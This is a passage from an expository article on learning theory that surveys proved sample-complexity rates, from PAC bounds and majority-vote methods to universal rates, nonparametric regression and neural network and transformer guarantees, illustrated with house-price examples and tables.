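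In 1994 Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found a method of this kind, the one-inclusion graph. It lists every way the class can label the n training houses and the new house, and draws an arrow between any two labelings that differ on only one house. The directions can be chosen so that at most d_VC arrows leave any labeling. To predict one house's label from the others, the method finds the labelings that agree with the known labels. If there are two, it predicts the label given by the one the arrow points to. It is wrong only if that arrow leaves the true labeling, which happens for at most d_VC of the n + 1 houses. The new house is equally likely to be any of them, so the expected error is at most d_VC/(n + 1). With d_VC = 10 and 999 examples, this bound is 1%.

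This guarantee is for the average error over training sets. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) describes cases where the error is of order d_VC/(δn) with probability δ. One training set in a hundred can then give an error about a hundred times the usual size, so the method does not meet the PAC standard.

### Majority votes settle the clean case

Hans Simon made the key advance in 2015 by taking a majority vote among several rules. Suppose rule A has error a. A separate set of m examples contains about a·m houses that A gets wrong. Rule B is trained on that set and gets all of these houses right, so its error within the region of A's mistakes is at most of order d_VC·ln(a·m/d_VC)/(a·m). Multiplying by a gives the probability that both rules are wrong, which is at most of order d_VC·ln(a·m/d_VC)/m. If A has the usual ERM error, a·m/d_VC is about ln(m/d_VC), so the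 logarithmic factor falls from ln(m/d_VC) to about ln(ln(m/d_VC)). When m/d_VC is a million, it falls from 13.8 to 2.6.

Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed the remaining factor, which settled the realizable rate. His method trains rules on many overlapping parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. It chooses the parts recursively in three groups, and each group leaves out a block of examples that the other two train on. This takes about n^0.79 parts, or 57,000 for a million examples. Larsen proved that bagging, which Leo Breiman proposed in 1996, is also optimal. Bagging draws its training sets at random from the data, with replacement, and for a million examples about 340 such sets are enough for 99% certainty.

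An even simpler method splits the data into three equal parts, runs ERM on each and takes the majority vote. Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that its expected error is of order d_VC/n, but their high-probability guarantee still contained an extra factor, the logarithm of a logarithm. They also studied Simon's variant, which trains the three rules on one third, two thirds and all of the data, and proved that in some cases its error is larger by that factor. The extra data make the rules' mistakes more alike. In June 2026, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that the version with separate thirds achieves the optimal rate at every confidence level.

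In the example with 1,000 house types, splitting 4,600 examples among three rules gives each about 1,530. All three rules can still have an error of 1%. If each rule's ten exceptions are a random selection from the types missing from its training data, the vote is wrong on about 0.03% of houses. If they are the first ten missing types in an order shared by all three rules, the mistakes overlap more and the vote's error is about 0.5%. The theorem is about the worst source of data. On ordinary data, a vote may well do worse than a single rule, because each voter trains on only a third of the examples.

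### Between clean and noisy data

In the agnostic worst case, ERM achieves the optimal rate √(d_VC/n) without an extra logarithmic factor. But that rate is the same whether the best rule in the class is wrong once in a million cases or a third of the time. Let L* be the error of that best rule, which is the irreducible error plus the approximation error. Two rules can only disagree where one of them is wrong, so two rules with errors close to L* disagree on a share p of at most about 2L* of cases. Putting this p into the standard deviation √(p/n) suggests an excess error of about √(L*·d_VC/n), which shrinks with L*.

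ERM comes close to this. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, proved that ERM, like every other method that returns a rule from the class, loses a factor of √ln(1/L*) in the worst case, which is about 2 when L* is 1%. They also built a better method, but its guarantee had extra logarithmic factors for very small L*. In August 2026, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026), closed the gap for every L*:

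excess error ≈ √(L*·d_VC/n) + d_VC/n

This matches a lower limit from work by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi in the 1990s, and the method doesn't require the value of L*. The proof extends the one-inclusion graph to all labelings, including those that no rule in the class produces. If the best rule makes k mistakes on a labeling, the number of arrows that leave it is at most k plus terms proportional to √(d_VC·k) and d_VC. Dividing by n turns these terms into L*, √(L*·d_VC/n) and d_VC/n. The method then averages predictors trained on more and more of the data, so that the guarantee holds with high probability as well as on average.

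The two parts of the excess error are equal when n = d_VC/L*. For smaller n the guarantee falls roughly as 1/n, and for larger n roughly as 1/√n. At the bend, the best rule makes about d_VC mistakes on the training set. With fewer mistakes than that, the data are hardly distinguishable from clean data. For d_VC = 10 and L* = 1%, the bend is at 1,000 examples:

| Training examples n | d_VC/n | √(L*·d_VC/n) | Sum | Slope of the sum at n |
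|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0032 | 0.0042 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00032 | 0.00033 | 0.52 |

The change is gradual, happening as the number of examples grows by several factors of ten. If an engineer measured such a curve up to 1,000 examples and extended it with a slope of 0.75, the predicted error at a million examples would be too low by a factor of about three.

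### How large the constants are

The numbers in the table leave out constant factors, which are very large in the proofs. Mathiasen and colleagues multiply the whole expression by 7·10⁸. With d_VC = 10 and L* = 1%, their theorem guarantees an excess error of 1% with 99% certainty only after about 7·10²⁰ examples. The position of the bend is also uncertain, because it is proportional to the square of the ratio between the two terms' true constants.

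In the realizable case the range is narrower, because the proofs for some methods have small constants. The table shows the number of examples for an error of 1% when d_VC = 10, with 99% certainty except where it gives an average.

| Result | Examples |
|---|---|
| Lower limit for any method | 456 |
| One-inclusion graph, error of 1% on average | 999 |
| Vote of one-inclusion predictors | about 15,000 |
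| Majority of three | about 15 billion |

Hanneke quotes the lower limit from work in the 1980s. The figure for the vote of one-inclusion predictors follows from a theorem with a constant of 9.64 in Pabbaraju's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (2026). Rawal and Zhivotovskiy accepted a constant of 10⁷ for the majority of three to keep their proof short. The majority of three almost certainly doesn't need a million times as many examples as the vote. Bounds like these show how the best guarantee scales with n, but we can't use them to predict the error of a particular model.

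These theorems usually give no useful bound on the error of large neural networks. A network's VC dimension is typically at least comparable to its number of parameters, which often exceeds n, so d_VC/n is above 1. The theorems therefore don't explain why the networks in double-descent experiments predict well after fitting their training data exactly.

### Noise that leaves few borderline cases

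The slow 1/√n rate comes from sources with many cases in which each answer has a probability near 50%, which makes it hard to tell which is more likely. If such cases are rare, the excess error can fall faster even when many labels are wrong. Two well-known assumptions make this precise. Both require the right decision rule to be in the class and limit how severe the label noise can be (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*).

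Massart's condition rules out borderline cases. Suppose every house has either at least a 70% chance or at most a 30% chance of selling within a month. Predicting the less likely outcome for a house then raises the chance of error by at least 40 percentage points. A rule that differs from the best one on a share p of houses therefore has an excess error E of at least 0.4p, so p is at most 2.5E. Errors in comparing the rules are of order √(d_VC·p/n). Substituting 2.5E for p and setting this equal to E gives E ≈ 2.5·d_VC/n. The exponent is 1, although up to 30% of labels go against the best rule. With d_VC = 10 and 100,000 examples, E is about 0.00025, compared with 0.0055 for the worst source with L* = 30%.

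Tsybakov's condition allows borderline cases but limits their number. It requires the share of cases whose probability lies within t of 50% to be at most proportional to t^κ. A larger κ means fewer borderline cases. The rate follows from the same steps:

1. A rule that differs from the best one on a share p of cases does the least harm if these are the most uncertain cases. Their probabilities then differ from 50% by up to about p^(1/κ), so E is at least of order p·p^(1/κ).
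2. Turned around, p is at most of order E^(κ/(1+κ)).
3. Setting E equal to √(d_VC·p/n) gives E ≈ (d_VC/n)^((1+κ)/(2+κ)), up to logarithmic factors.

| κ | Data exponent β | Data needed to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no restriction) | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 0.83 | 2.3 times |
| no borderline cases (Massart) | 1 | 2 times |

If the chance of a quick sale rises steadily from 30% at the motorway to 70% at the river, κ is 1, because the length of road where the chance is within t of 50% is proportional to t. If the chance jumps from 30% to 70% at a railway line, Massart's condition holds. The number of borderline cases is one proved reason why the learning rate differs between tasks. But it only moves β between 1/2 and 1, so it can't explain the exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured, which were lower. Those exponents don't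 contradict the theorems, which compare a method with the best rule in a fixed class and require n to be well above d_VC.

### A slow rate without any noise

The rate can also be slow when the inputs fully determine the labels, if the right rule is not in the class. Suppose 50.5% of houses sell quickly, and the inputs determine which ones in a complicated way, but the class contains only two rules, "every house sells quickly" and "no house does". If no two houses are alike, the labels look like tosses of a slightly biased coin, and finding the better rule still takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. Better inputs can therefore remove the label noise without changing the exponent of 1/2.

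If the inputs repeat, a method can memorize their labels. Ben-David and colleagues consider classes in which any two rules disagree on at most K possible inputs. With d_VC and δ fixed, their method needs about K^(1/3)/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with K/ε in an earlier result. The excess error then falls as 1/n, but this rate helps only once n is much larger than K^(1/3).

### More than two answers

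With many possible answers, a single dimension is no longer enough. The Natarajan dimension d_N is the largest number of inputs to which we can assign two different candidate answers each, so that the class contains a rule for every combination of choices. The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension d_DS is the largest number of inputs for which some finite set of the class's labelings contains, for every labeling in the set and every input, another labeling that differs only on that input. This condition is weaker, so d_DS is never smaller than d_N. For yes-or-no questions, both equal d_VC.

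*Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2025) showed that the two dimensions govern different parts of the task. Its method uses some of the data to make a short list of plausible answers for each input, then uses the rest to choose among them. Making the list is a realizable-type problem, with an error that falls as 1/n, while choosing from it is an agnostic problem. The paper also points out that ERM can fail completely on some hypothesis classes with unlimited possible answers, even though other methods can learn those classes.

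Pabbaraju then proved that the realizable case takes on the order of d_DS/ε examples, which removed a factor of √d_DS from the earlier guarantee. In August 2026, Li, Han and colleagues, in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026), combined these results into a rate for every L*, up to logarithmic factors:

excess error ≈ √(L*·d_N/n) + d_DS/n

The number of possible answers does not appear in the bound. The bend comes where the two terms are equal, at n = d_DS²/(L*·d_N), which can be much later than for yes-or-no questions. With d_N = 10, d_DS = 100 and L* = 1%, it comes at 100,000 examples instead of 1,000. The bound on excess error there is about 0.002, but the guarantee is weaker for smaller n, because a large d_DS means the first stage needs more examples.

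### Chains of reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. They produce this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the text before it. If a chain counts as correct only when every token is right, a chain of 1,000 tokens seems to require a much more accurate model than a single token does, and therefore much more training data.

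Li proved in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) that the guarantee in the realizable case does not depend on the length of the chain. The number of complete chains needed is of order (d_DS + log(1/δ))/ε, where d_DS is the DS dimension of the class of next-token rules and ε is the share of chains with any mistake. A rough explanation is that a longer chain has more places to go wrong but also shows the same rule applied more often. This alone is not a proof, because the tokens in a chain are not independent examples. Earlier guarantees either grew with the logarithm of the length or used measures of complexity that can be much larger than d_DS.

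Li found a class where d_DS rises from 2 to at least 3 when we go from single tokens to whole chains. This rules out the obvious proof, which would show that d_DS doesn't increase. The theorem's proof instead uses the parity dimension, which never increases in this step and never exceeds d_DS. The theorem assumes that one fixed rule in the class produced every chain without errors, so it does not cover chains written by people, which contain slips and often have several acceptable next steps.

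## Proved rates when the data source is held fixed

A worst-case guarantee bounds the error for the hardest data source, which can change with the number of training examples, n. But an engineer who collects more house sales from one city keeps drawing data from the same source.

### One rare input

Suppose houseboats make up a share p of all sales. A method predicts houseboats wrongly until one appears in its training set, and predicts every other home correctly. The chance that n sales include no houseboat is (1 − p)^n, so the expected error is p(1 − p)^n. For p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this error is about 4×10⁻⁷.

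For any given n, the error is largest when p is 1/(n + 1). A more common type of home would probably have appeared in the training data already, and a rarer one would affect fewer predictions. At that p, the error is about 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. For n = 1,000, this is 0.00037, about 850 times the error for p = 0.01 at the same n.

| Share p of the rare type | Error at n = 100 | Error at n = 1,000 | Error at n = 10,000 |
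|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0037 | 0.0000004 | 2×10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.00037 | 0.00000005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.000037 |
| Worst p for each n | 0.0037 | 0.00037 | 0.000037 |

The first three rows are learning curves, and each falls exponentially. The last row is the upper envelope of all the curves, and it falls only as 1/n. It matches a different curve in each column, so no single source has it as its learning curve. Antos and Lugosi made this objection to worst-case lower limits in the 1990s, as recounted in *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023).

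### Three possible rates

What can a method guarantee if the constants may differ from source to source? Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, answered this for yes-or-no questions in the realizable case. In their definition, a class of rules is learnable at the universal rate R(n) if one method has an expected error of at most C·R(c·n) on every source, where C and c are positive constants that may depend on the source. A worst-case rate needs the same constants for all sources. They proved that every class with at least three rules has one of three optimal rates:

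- exponential, written e^(−n);
- 1/n;
- arbitrarily slow, which means that some method's error approaches zero on every source, but for any method and any rate we name in advance, there is a source on which the error exceeds that rate at infinitely many n.

Kalavasis, Velegkas and Karbasi (2022) proved in *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* that the same three rates apply when there are more than two possible answers, provided the number of answers is finite.

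Price thresholds illustrate how the exponential rate differs from 1/n. Each rule has the form "a house sells slowly if its price is at least t", with all prices in whole dollars. One method finds the cheapest slow sale in the training set and predicts a slow sale for every house at or above that price. If there are no slow sales in the training set, it predicts a quick sale for every house. Any given source with slow sales has a lowest price at which they occur, and a house drawn from that source has some fixed probability p of being at exactly that price. Once the training set contains such a house, the method makes no more mistakes. Its expected error is therefore at most (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows.

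If prices can be any real number, there may be no such house. With prices spread evenly from 0 to 1, the nearest training prices above and below t are each about 1/n away on average, and a method can't tell from the data where t lies between them. Putting the threshold halfway gives an average error of 1/(2n). A method could do better on a particular source by favouring the right t, but for every method there is some fixed source on which the error is of order 1/n at infinitely many n. The worst-case rate is 1/n for both kinds of price, since both classes have a VC dimension of 1.

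Error can fall arbitrarily slowly when the class contains every possible rule on the whole numbers. For example, the inputs could be catalogue numbers, where the answer for one reveals nothing about the answer for another. A method can only guess the answer for a number it hasn't seen, and the total probability of unseen numbers can fall as slowly as we like if the source has enough rare ones.

### The trees that decide the rate

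Bousquet and colleagues derive a class's rate from a game. In each round, an opponent names an input, the learner predicts its answer, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong. The opponent may do this as long as some rule in the class agrees with all the answers so far. A Littlestone tree is a complete plan for the opponent. The top node holds the first input, each of the two possible answers leads to a node with another input, and the answers along each finite path must agree with some rule in the class.

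With real-valued thresholds, the opponent can ask about the middle of the price range, then the middle of whichever half is left, and so on forever, so this class has an infinite Littlestone tree. With whole-dollar thresholds, suppose the opponent starts at $1,000,000. If the answer is "slow sale", t has only a million possible values, and about 20 more questions are enough to find it. That branch is finite for any opening price, so this class has no infinite tree. The learner always makes a finite number of mistakes, but that number has no limit that can be set in advance, because the opponent can always start with a higher price.

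The optimal rate is exponential exactly when a class has no infinite Littlestone tree. Then the learner has a strategy that makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence of examples. On random data, the method splits the training set into batches, runs the strategy on each, and takes a majority vote. Once the batches are large enough for the source, each one produces a perfect predictor with probability well above one half. The chance that most of them fail then falls exponentially with the number of batches.

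A VCL tree, named after Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone, is like a Littlestone tree, except that a node on level k holds k inputs and has a branch for each of the 2^k ways of answering them. Classes with an infinite VCL tree have arbitrarily slow rates. Classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree have the rate 1/n, which a method using the one-inclusion graph achieves. A class with finite VC dimension can't have an infinite VCL tree, because its rules can't give every combination of answers to the d_VC + 1 inputs in a node on level d_VC + 1. The class of all rules on the whole numbers has an infinite VCL tree, since each node can use new numbers.

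A class with infinite VC dimension can still have an exponential rate. Suppose a country has districts k = 1, 2, 3, ..., district k has k houses, and each rule places all slow sales in a single district. Every way of labeling the houses in a district matches some rule, so d_VC is infinite and no worst-case guarantee exists. But once the training set contains a slow sale, the district is known and only finitely many rules remain possible.

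### What ERM achieves

Several rules may fit the training data equally well, and a guarantee for ERM must hold whichever one it selects. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) shows that ERM has four possible rates in the realizable case: e^(−n), 1/n, log(n)/n and arbitrarily slow. ERM achieves the exponential rate only if the class of candidate rules is finite.

Whole-dollar thresholds form an infinite class, and ERM guarantees only a 1/n rate for them. The difficult sources are those where every house sells quickly. ERM may put the threshold one dollar above the most expensive house in the training set, and it will be wrong about every house that costs more. If prices of $1, $2, $3 and so on have probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, ERM with this choice of threshold has an expected error of about 0.7/n. The method that predicts no slow sales until the training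 set contains one makes no mistakes on this source.

### Four rates when labels are noisy

In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (January 2026), Hanneke and Moran extended the theory to the agnostic case, where excess error is measured against the best rule in the class. They found four optimal rates: e^(−n), e^(−o(n)), o(n^(−1/2)) and arbitrarily slow.

Finite classes have the exponential rate, and ERM achieves it. On a fixed source, the error of any worse rule exceeds that of the best rule by at least some gap ε. With K rules, the chance that ERM picks a worse one is at most 2K·e^(−ε²n/2). For two rules with errors of 30% and 31%, this bound is about 3% at 100,000 examples and 10⁻⁸ at 400,000. The worst-case rate is slower, at 1/√n, because it uses the hardest source for each n, and the gap on that source shrinks as n grows.

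In an infinite class, the errors of other rules can come arbitrarily close to the best, so there may be no smallest gap. If the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, its optimal rate is e^(−o(n)), where o(n) stands for functions that grow more slowly than n. For any such function, some method achieves the corresponding rate on every source, up to constants. For example, some method achieves e^(−n/log n). But no method achieves a true exponential rate on every source. The difference matters little in practice, since n/log n is more than 1,000 at n = 10,000.

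Classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree have the rate o(n^(−1/2)). A single method's excess error falls faster than 1/√n on every source, but how much faster depends on the source, and no exponent above 1/2 holds for all sources. The error in comparing a candidate rule with a best rule is about √(p/n), where p is the share of cases on which the two disagree. For a fixed source, p shrinks towards zero as more data eliminate the worse candidates, which produces the improvement over 1/√n. Learning remains arbitrarily slow for classes with an infinite VCL tree.

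ERM again does worse on some classes. In *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, Hanneke and Xu (2025) proved that it achieves a rate of e^(−n) for finite classes and o(n^(−1/2)) for infinite classes with finite VC dimension, and is arbitrarily slow for all others.

| Class of rules | Optimal, realizable | ERM, realizable | Optimal, agnostic | ERM, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any finite class | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
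| Thresholds on whole numbers | e^(−n) | 1/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| "Yes" for exactly one whole number | e^(−n) | log(n)/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Slow sales in one district only | e^(−n) | arbitrarily slow | e^(−o(n)) | arbitrarily slow |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Straight lines on a map | 1/n | log(n)/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| All rules on whole numbers | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

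A method with the best worst-case guarantee may not have the best rate on a fixed source. Suppose we have M candidate formulas for house prices and score them by squared error on n training examples. The best worst-case excess error is of order (log M)/n. A method that picks a single formula can guarantee only √((log M)/n), so reaching the better rate requires averaging several formulas. But on any fixed source, picking the formula with the lowest training error gives an exponential rate, which many averaging methods don't achieve. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, proved that one kind of weighted average, Q-aggregation, achieves both rates. They also proved that for infinite lists of formulas, a method has to weaken one guarantee to strengthen the other.

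### When the final rate begins

Universal rates describe what happens as n goes to infinity. Because C and c depend on the source, which we don't know, the theorems don't tell us at what n the final rate begins. Suppose whole-dollar prices are spread evenly over a million values, with t in the middle. We use the method that looks for the cheapest slow sale:

| Training sales n | Expected error | 1/n |
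|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000095 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000006 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00000000005 | 0.0000001 |

The optimal rate for this class is exponential, but up to 100,000 sales the error falls almost exactly as 1/n. An engineer with fewer than a million sales would measure β = 1 and would be right to use it for planning.

For the realizable case, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) bound the error by a term of order d/n plus a term that shrinks faster. Here d is a new dimension, based on VCL trees, that depends only on the class and is never larger than d_VC. For classes where d is finite, we therefore know the long-run size of the error up to a constant factor. But the faster-shrinking term still depends on the source, and it can remain the larger of the two up to any given sample size.

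### Where fractional powers fit in

None of the optimal rates is a power such as n^(−0.3), although measured curves often have such exponents. The theorems classify the rates a method can guarantee for a whole class, but an individual source can have a different curve. On the road where the chance of a quick sale rises steadily from 30% to 70%, fitting a threshold by ERM gives a β of about 2/3, which is consistent with o(n^(−1/2)). In an arbitrarily slow class, a source can have a curve close to n^(−0.3), for example if it contains many rare inputs of different frequencies.

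The absence of fractional powers also depends on the loss. In *Universal Rates for Regression*, Attias, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) studied the prediction of numbers from noiseless data. If a prediction counts as wrong whenever it misses by more than a fixed amount, the same three rates appear, up to logarithmic factors. If the loss is the absolute size of the miss, almost any rate slower than 1/n, including n^(−0.3), is essentially the best possible for some class. The classes they construct to show this divide the inputs into blocks. Later blocks are larger, so they take more data to learn, but mistakes on them are smaller. The sizes of the blocks and mistakes together determine the exponent.

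The exponents Hestness and colleagues measured are also compatible with these theorems, because they come from a limited range of n and the error could start to fall faster at larger n.

For a neural network, that decline may not begin until there is far more data than any available dataset contains. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent at most 2^32,000,000 different rules. Because this class is finite, the network's excess classification error would eventually fall exponentially on every source if training always found the best fit. But even with a gap ε of one percentage point, the bound 2K·e^(−ε²n/2) doesn't drop below 1 until n reaches about 440 billion. With so many rules, the smallest gap is probably far narrower, so the bound would require even more data.

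## Proved rates for smooth functions and neural networks

Fractional exponents do appear in guarantees for smooth functions. For a function of d inputs with smoothness s, the earlier method of fitting a polynomial in each cell of a grid has an excess squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)) over the best possible predictor. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that no method can guarantee a faster rate for all functions of that smoothness, so this is the minimax rate. (Stone's paper gives it for the unsquared error, where the exponent is half as large.)

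### Bumps too small to detect

The proof uses a function with small bumps whose direction is hard to detect from the data. Suppose we have a million sales along the road from the motorway to the river, with a noise variance of 1. The average price is flat except for one bump, up or down, in each of 100 equal stretches. If the slope can't exceed 1, a bump 0.01 wide can be at most 0.005 high. Each stretch has about 10,000 sales, and even the best test of whether its bump points up or down is wrong 39% of the time. So no method can do much better than predicting a flat price, which has an average squared error of 0.000008.

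With eight times as many sales, bulges half as wide and half as high are as hard to detect as the original bulges were with the original data, and missing them adds only a quarter as much error. This corresponds to an exponent of 2/3, which matches Stone's formula for s = 1 and d = 1.

The same steps work for any s and d. If we halve the width of a bump, its height must fall by a factor of 2^s to keep smoothness s. Detecting the lower bump takes 4^s times as many examples within its cell, and the cell covers 1/2^d of its former volume. So n must grow by a factor of 2^(2s+d) for the squared error to fall by a factor of 2^(2s), which gives β = 2s/(2s+d). Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University make this rigorous with a theorem about many candidate functions at once. If the data carry too little information to tell the candidates apart, every method has a substantial error on at least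 one of them.

These bumps shrink as n grows, so the hardest function changes with n, but a single function can have bumps of every width. For any method, there is a fixed smooth function on which the error is close to Stone's rate at infinitely many n. Holding the source fixed therefore helps much less here than it did for yes-or-no rules.

With s = 2, the exponent is 0.67 for two inputs and about 0.04 for a hundred, so halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data with two inputs and 67 million times as much with a hundred. Statisticians call this slowdown with more inputs the curse of dimensionality. Fan and Gu (2022), in *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression*, note that Stone's rate doesn't approach zero if the number of inputs grows as fast as log n. They give figures of about 200,000 input values for an ImageNet picture and about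 15 million pictures for the whole collection. With that many inputs and s = 2, going from one picture to 15 million would lower n^(−β) by 0.03%. Networks learn far faster than that on ImageNet, so the task must have some structure besides smoothness.

### Functions built from simpler ones

One such structure is composition. Suppose a house's price depends on twelve inputs, but only through four scores (for location, size, condition and surroundings), each computed from three inputs. A final function combines the four scores into a price. No single step involves more than four variables. In *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017), the rate for such functions is

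excess error ≈ the largest of n^(−2s_i/(2s_i+t_i)) over all steps i, up to logarithmic factors

where t_i is the number of variables in step i and s_i is its smoothness. With s = 2 throughout, β is 0.5 for the house prices, and halving the error takes four times as much data. Stone's formula with twelve inputs gives 0.25 and sixteen times.

If the final function has a bounded slope, a small error in a score changes the final price by at most a constant times that error. All the steps together are then about as hard to learn as the hardest one, which is why the rate depends on the worst step. If a later step has an unbounded slope, as a square root does near zero, it magnifies small errors, so the formula uses a lower effective smoothness for the steps before it.

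A step with many variables does not slow the rate if it is smooth enough. In an additive model, the price is a sum of d functions, one for each input. Adding them is a step with d variables, but it is infinitely smooth, so the exponent is 2s/(2s+1) for any d. Schmidt-Hieber also proved a matching lower limit on the error for compositions, using bumps placed in the hardest step, as long as no step has more variables than the stages before it.

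To choose the network's size, its designer needs to know only the smallest ratio s/t, as Fan and Gu note, not which inputs belong to which score. Schmidt-Hieber's networks also had to be sparse, with most weights at zero, but Kohler and Langer (2020) showed in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression* that ordinary fully connected networks reach the same exponent. For the house prices, the depth grows as log n and the width as n^(1/4), so the number of weights grows roughly as √n, the same rate as the best number of cells for a function of four variables with s = 2.

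### Barron's class

In the 1990s Andrew Barron proved a rate of about n^(−1/2) for a class of functions with any number of inputs. We can write each of these functions as a sum of waves that each vary in only one direction. If we multiply each wave's size by its frequency and add up the results, the total must be a finite number C.

A network with one hidden layer can approximate the sum by sampling. If we pick m waves at random, in proportion to their contributions, their average misses the function by a squared error of about C²/m. The number of inputs doesn't matter, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country. Each wave takes about d weights to describe, so the estimation error is about m·d/n. Balancing the two gives

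excess error ≈ 2C·√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors

The exponent is 1/2 for every d, but C can be enormous. Kohler and Langer remark that Barron's condition basically requires functions to become smoother as the number of inputs grows. Stone's formula also gives 1/2 when s = d/2, so a function of 100 inputs would need a smoothness of 50. But Barron's class contains some much rougher functions, such as those that vary in only one direction.

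### Data that vary in few directions

The inputs themselves may also have a simple structure. Suppose we record five things about each house on the road: latitude, longitude, distance to the motorway, distance to the river and traffic noise. All five depend on the house's position along the road, so the intrinsic dimension d* is 1. If we cut each input into ten parts, we get 100,000 cells, but if every input rises or falls steadily along the road, the houses occupy at most 46 of them. We only need estimates for occupied cells. In general their number grows as (1/width)^d*, so d* replaces d in Stone's formula:

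excess error ≈ n^(−2s/(2s+d*))

Real data usually lie near such a set, not exactly on it. In *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (Nagler and Langer, 2026), data that stray by up to δ still count as d*-dimensional if the cells are wider than about 3δ. For the road with s = 1, the best cell width is about n^(−1/3). If δ is 0.01, the cells are too narrow beyond about 37,000 sales, and the fast rate is no longer guaranteed. A dataset can therefore behave as if it had few dimensions at small n and more at large n.

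Nagler and Langer also combined intrinsic dimension with composition. Earlier work that used both had measured intrinsic dimension only at the input, but the intermediate scores may vary in few directions too. Suppose there are 100 inputs that vary in 20 directions, and the price depends on 50 scores, each computed from three inputs. The scores are so closely related that they vary in only four directions. With s = 2 for every step, the guarantees are:

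| Structure used | Dimension in the formula | Data exponent β | Data needed to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness only | 100 | 0.04 | 67 million times |
| Composition | 50 | 0.07 | about 12,000 times |
| Intrinsic dimension of the inputs | 20 | 0.17 | 64 times |
| Both, at every step | 4 | 0.50 | 4 times |

In the combined theorem, each step has its own smoothness and intrinsic dimension, and the step with the largest ratio of dimension to smoothness determines the rate.

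### Why fixed features can be slower

A low intrinsic dimension also helps much simpler methods, such as nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the outcomes of the most similar examples. Nagler and Langer cite a 2011 proof that this method's error rate depends on the intrinsic dimension rather than the number of input variables. Composition is harder to exploit without learning new features.

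Schmidt-Hieber compares neural networks with wavelet series on functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), which depend only on the sum of the inputs. A wavelet series describes a function as a combination of small ripples at fixed places, and fitting it means estimating the amount of each ripple. Estimating an amount adds about 1/n to the squared error, while leaving the ripple out adds the square of its amount. A change in h affects ripples all over the input space, so the number of ripples that matter grows as (1/ripple width)^d. A network can learn to add up the inputs in its first layer, then use every example with a similar sum to estimate the same part of h. With s = 1 and ten inputs, β is 2/3 for the network but at most 1/6 for the wavelets. Halving the error therefore takes 2.8 times as much data for the network and at least 64 times as much for the wavelets.

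This lower limit applies to wavelet estimators. A statistician who suspected that only the sum of the inputs matters could add them up first, and wavelets would then work fine. The network's advantage is that nobody has to guess the right features beforehand.

When a neural network is extremely wide, its weights may hardly move during training, and its predictions then match those of a fixed-feature method called the neural tangent kernel. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) proves that this kernel can be exponentially worse than the best method on functions computed by certain deep networks of fixed size. The best possible error on those functions falls as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

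### Two kinds of result for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can learn a task in two ways. Developers can train their weights on examples of the task, or a user can put examples into the input of an already trained model without changing its weights. The second way is called in-context learning. Proofs from 2026 cover both, but n means something different in each.

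Lai and Sun (2026), in *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with C^{s,λ} Targets*, proved that standard transformers trained on the task reach Stone's rate up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, keep a fixed number of parameters as the number of training examples grows, while the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, get larger. The dimension d in Stone's rate is the number of tokens times the number of values per token. Ten tokens of eight values each give d = 80, so with s = 2, halving the error takes about two million times as much data. The theorem shows that transformers do as well as any method on smooth functions, but they are still subject to the curse of dimensionality. Language models read thousands of tokens, so smoothness alone can't explain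 how they learn.

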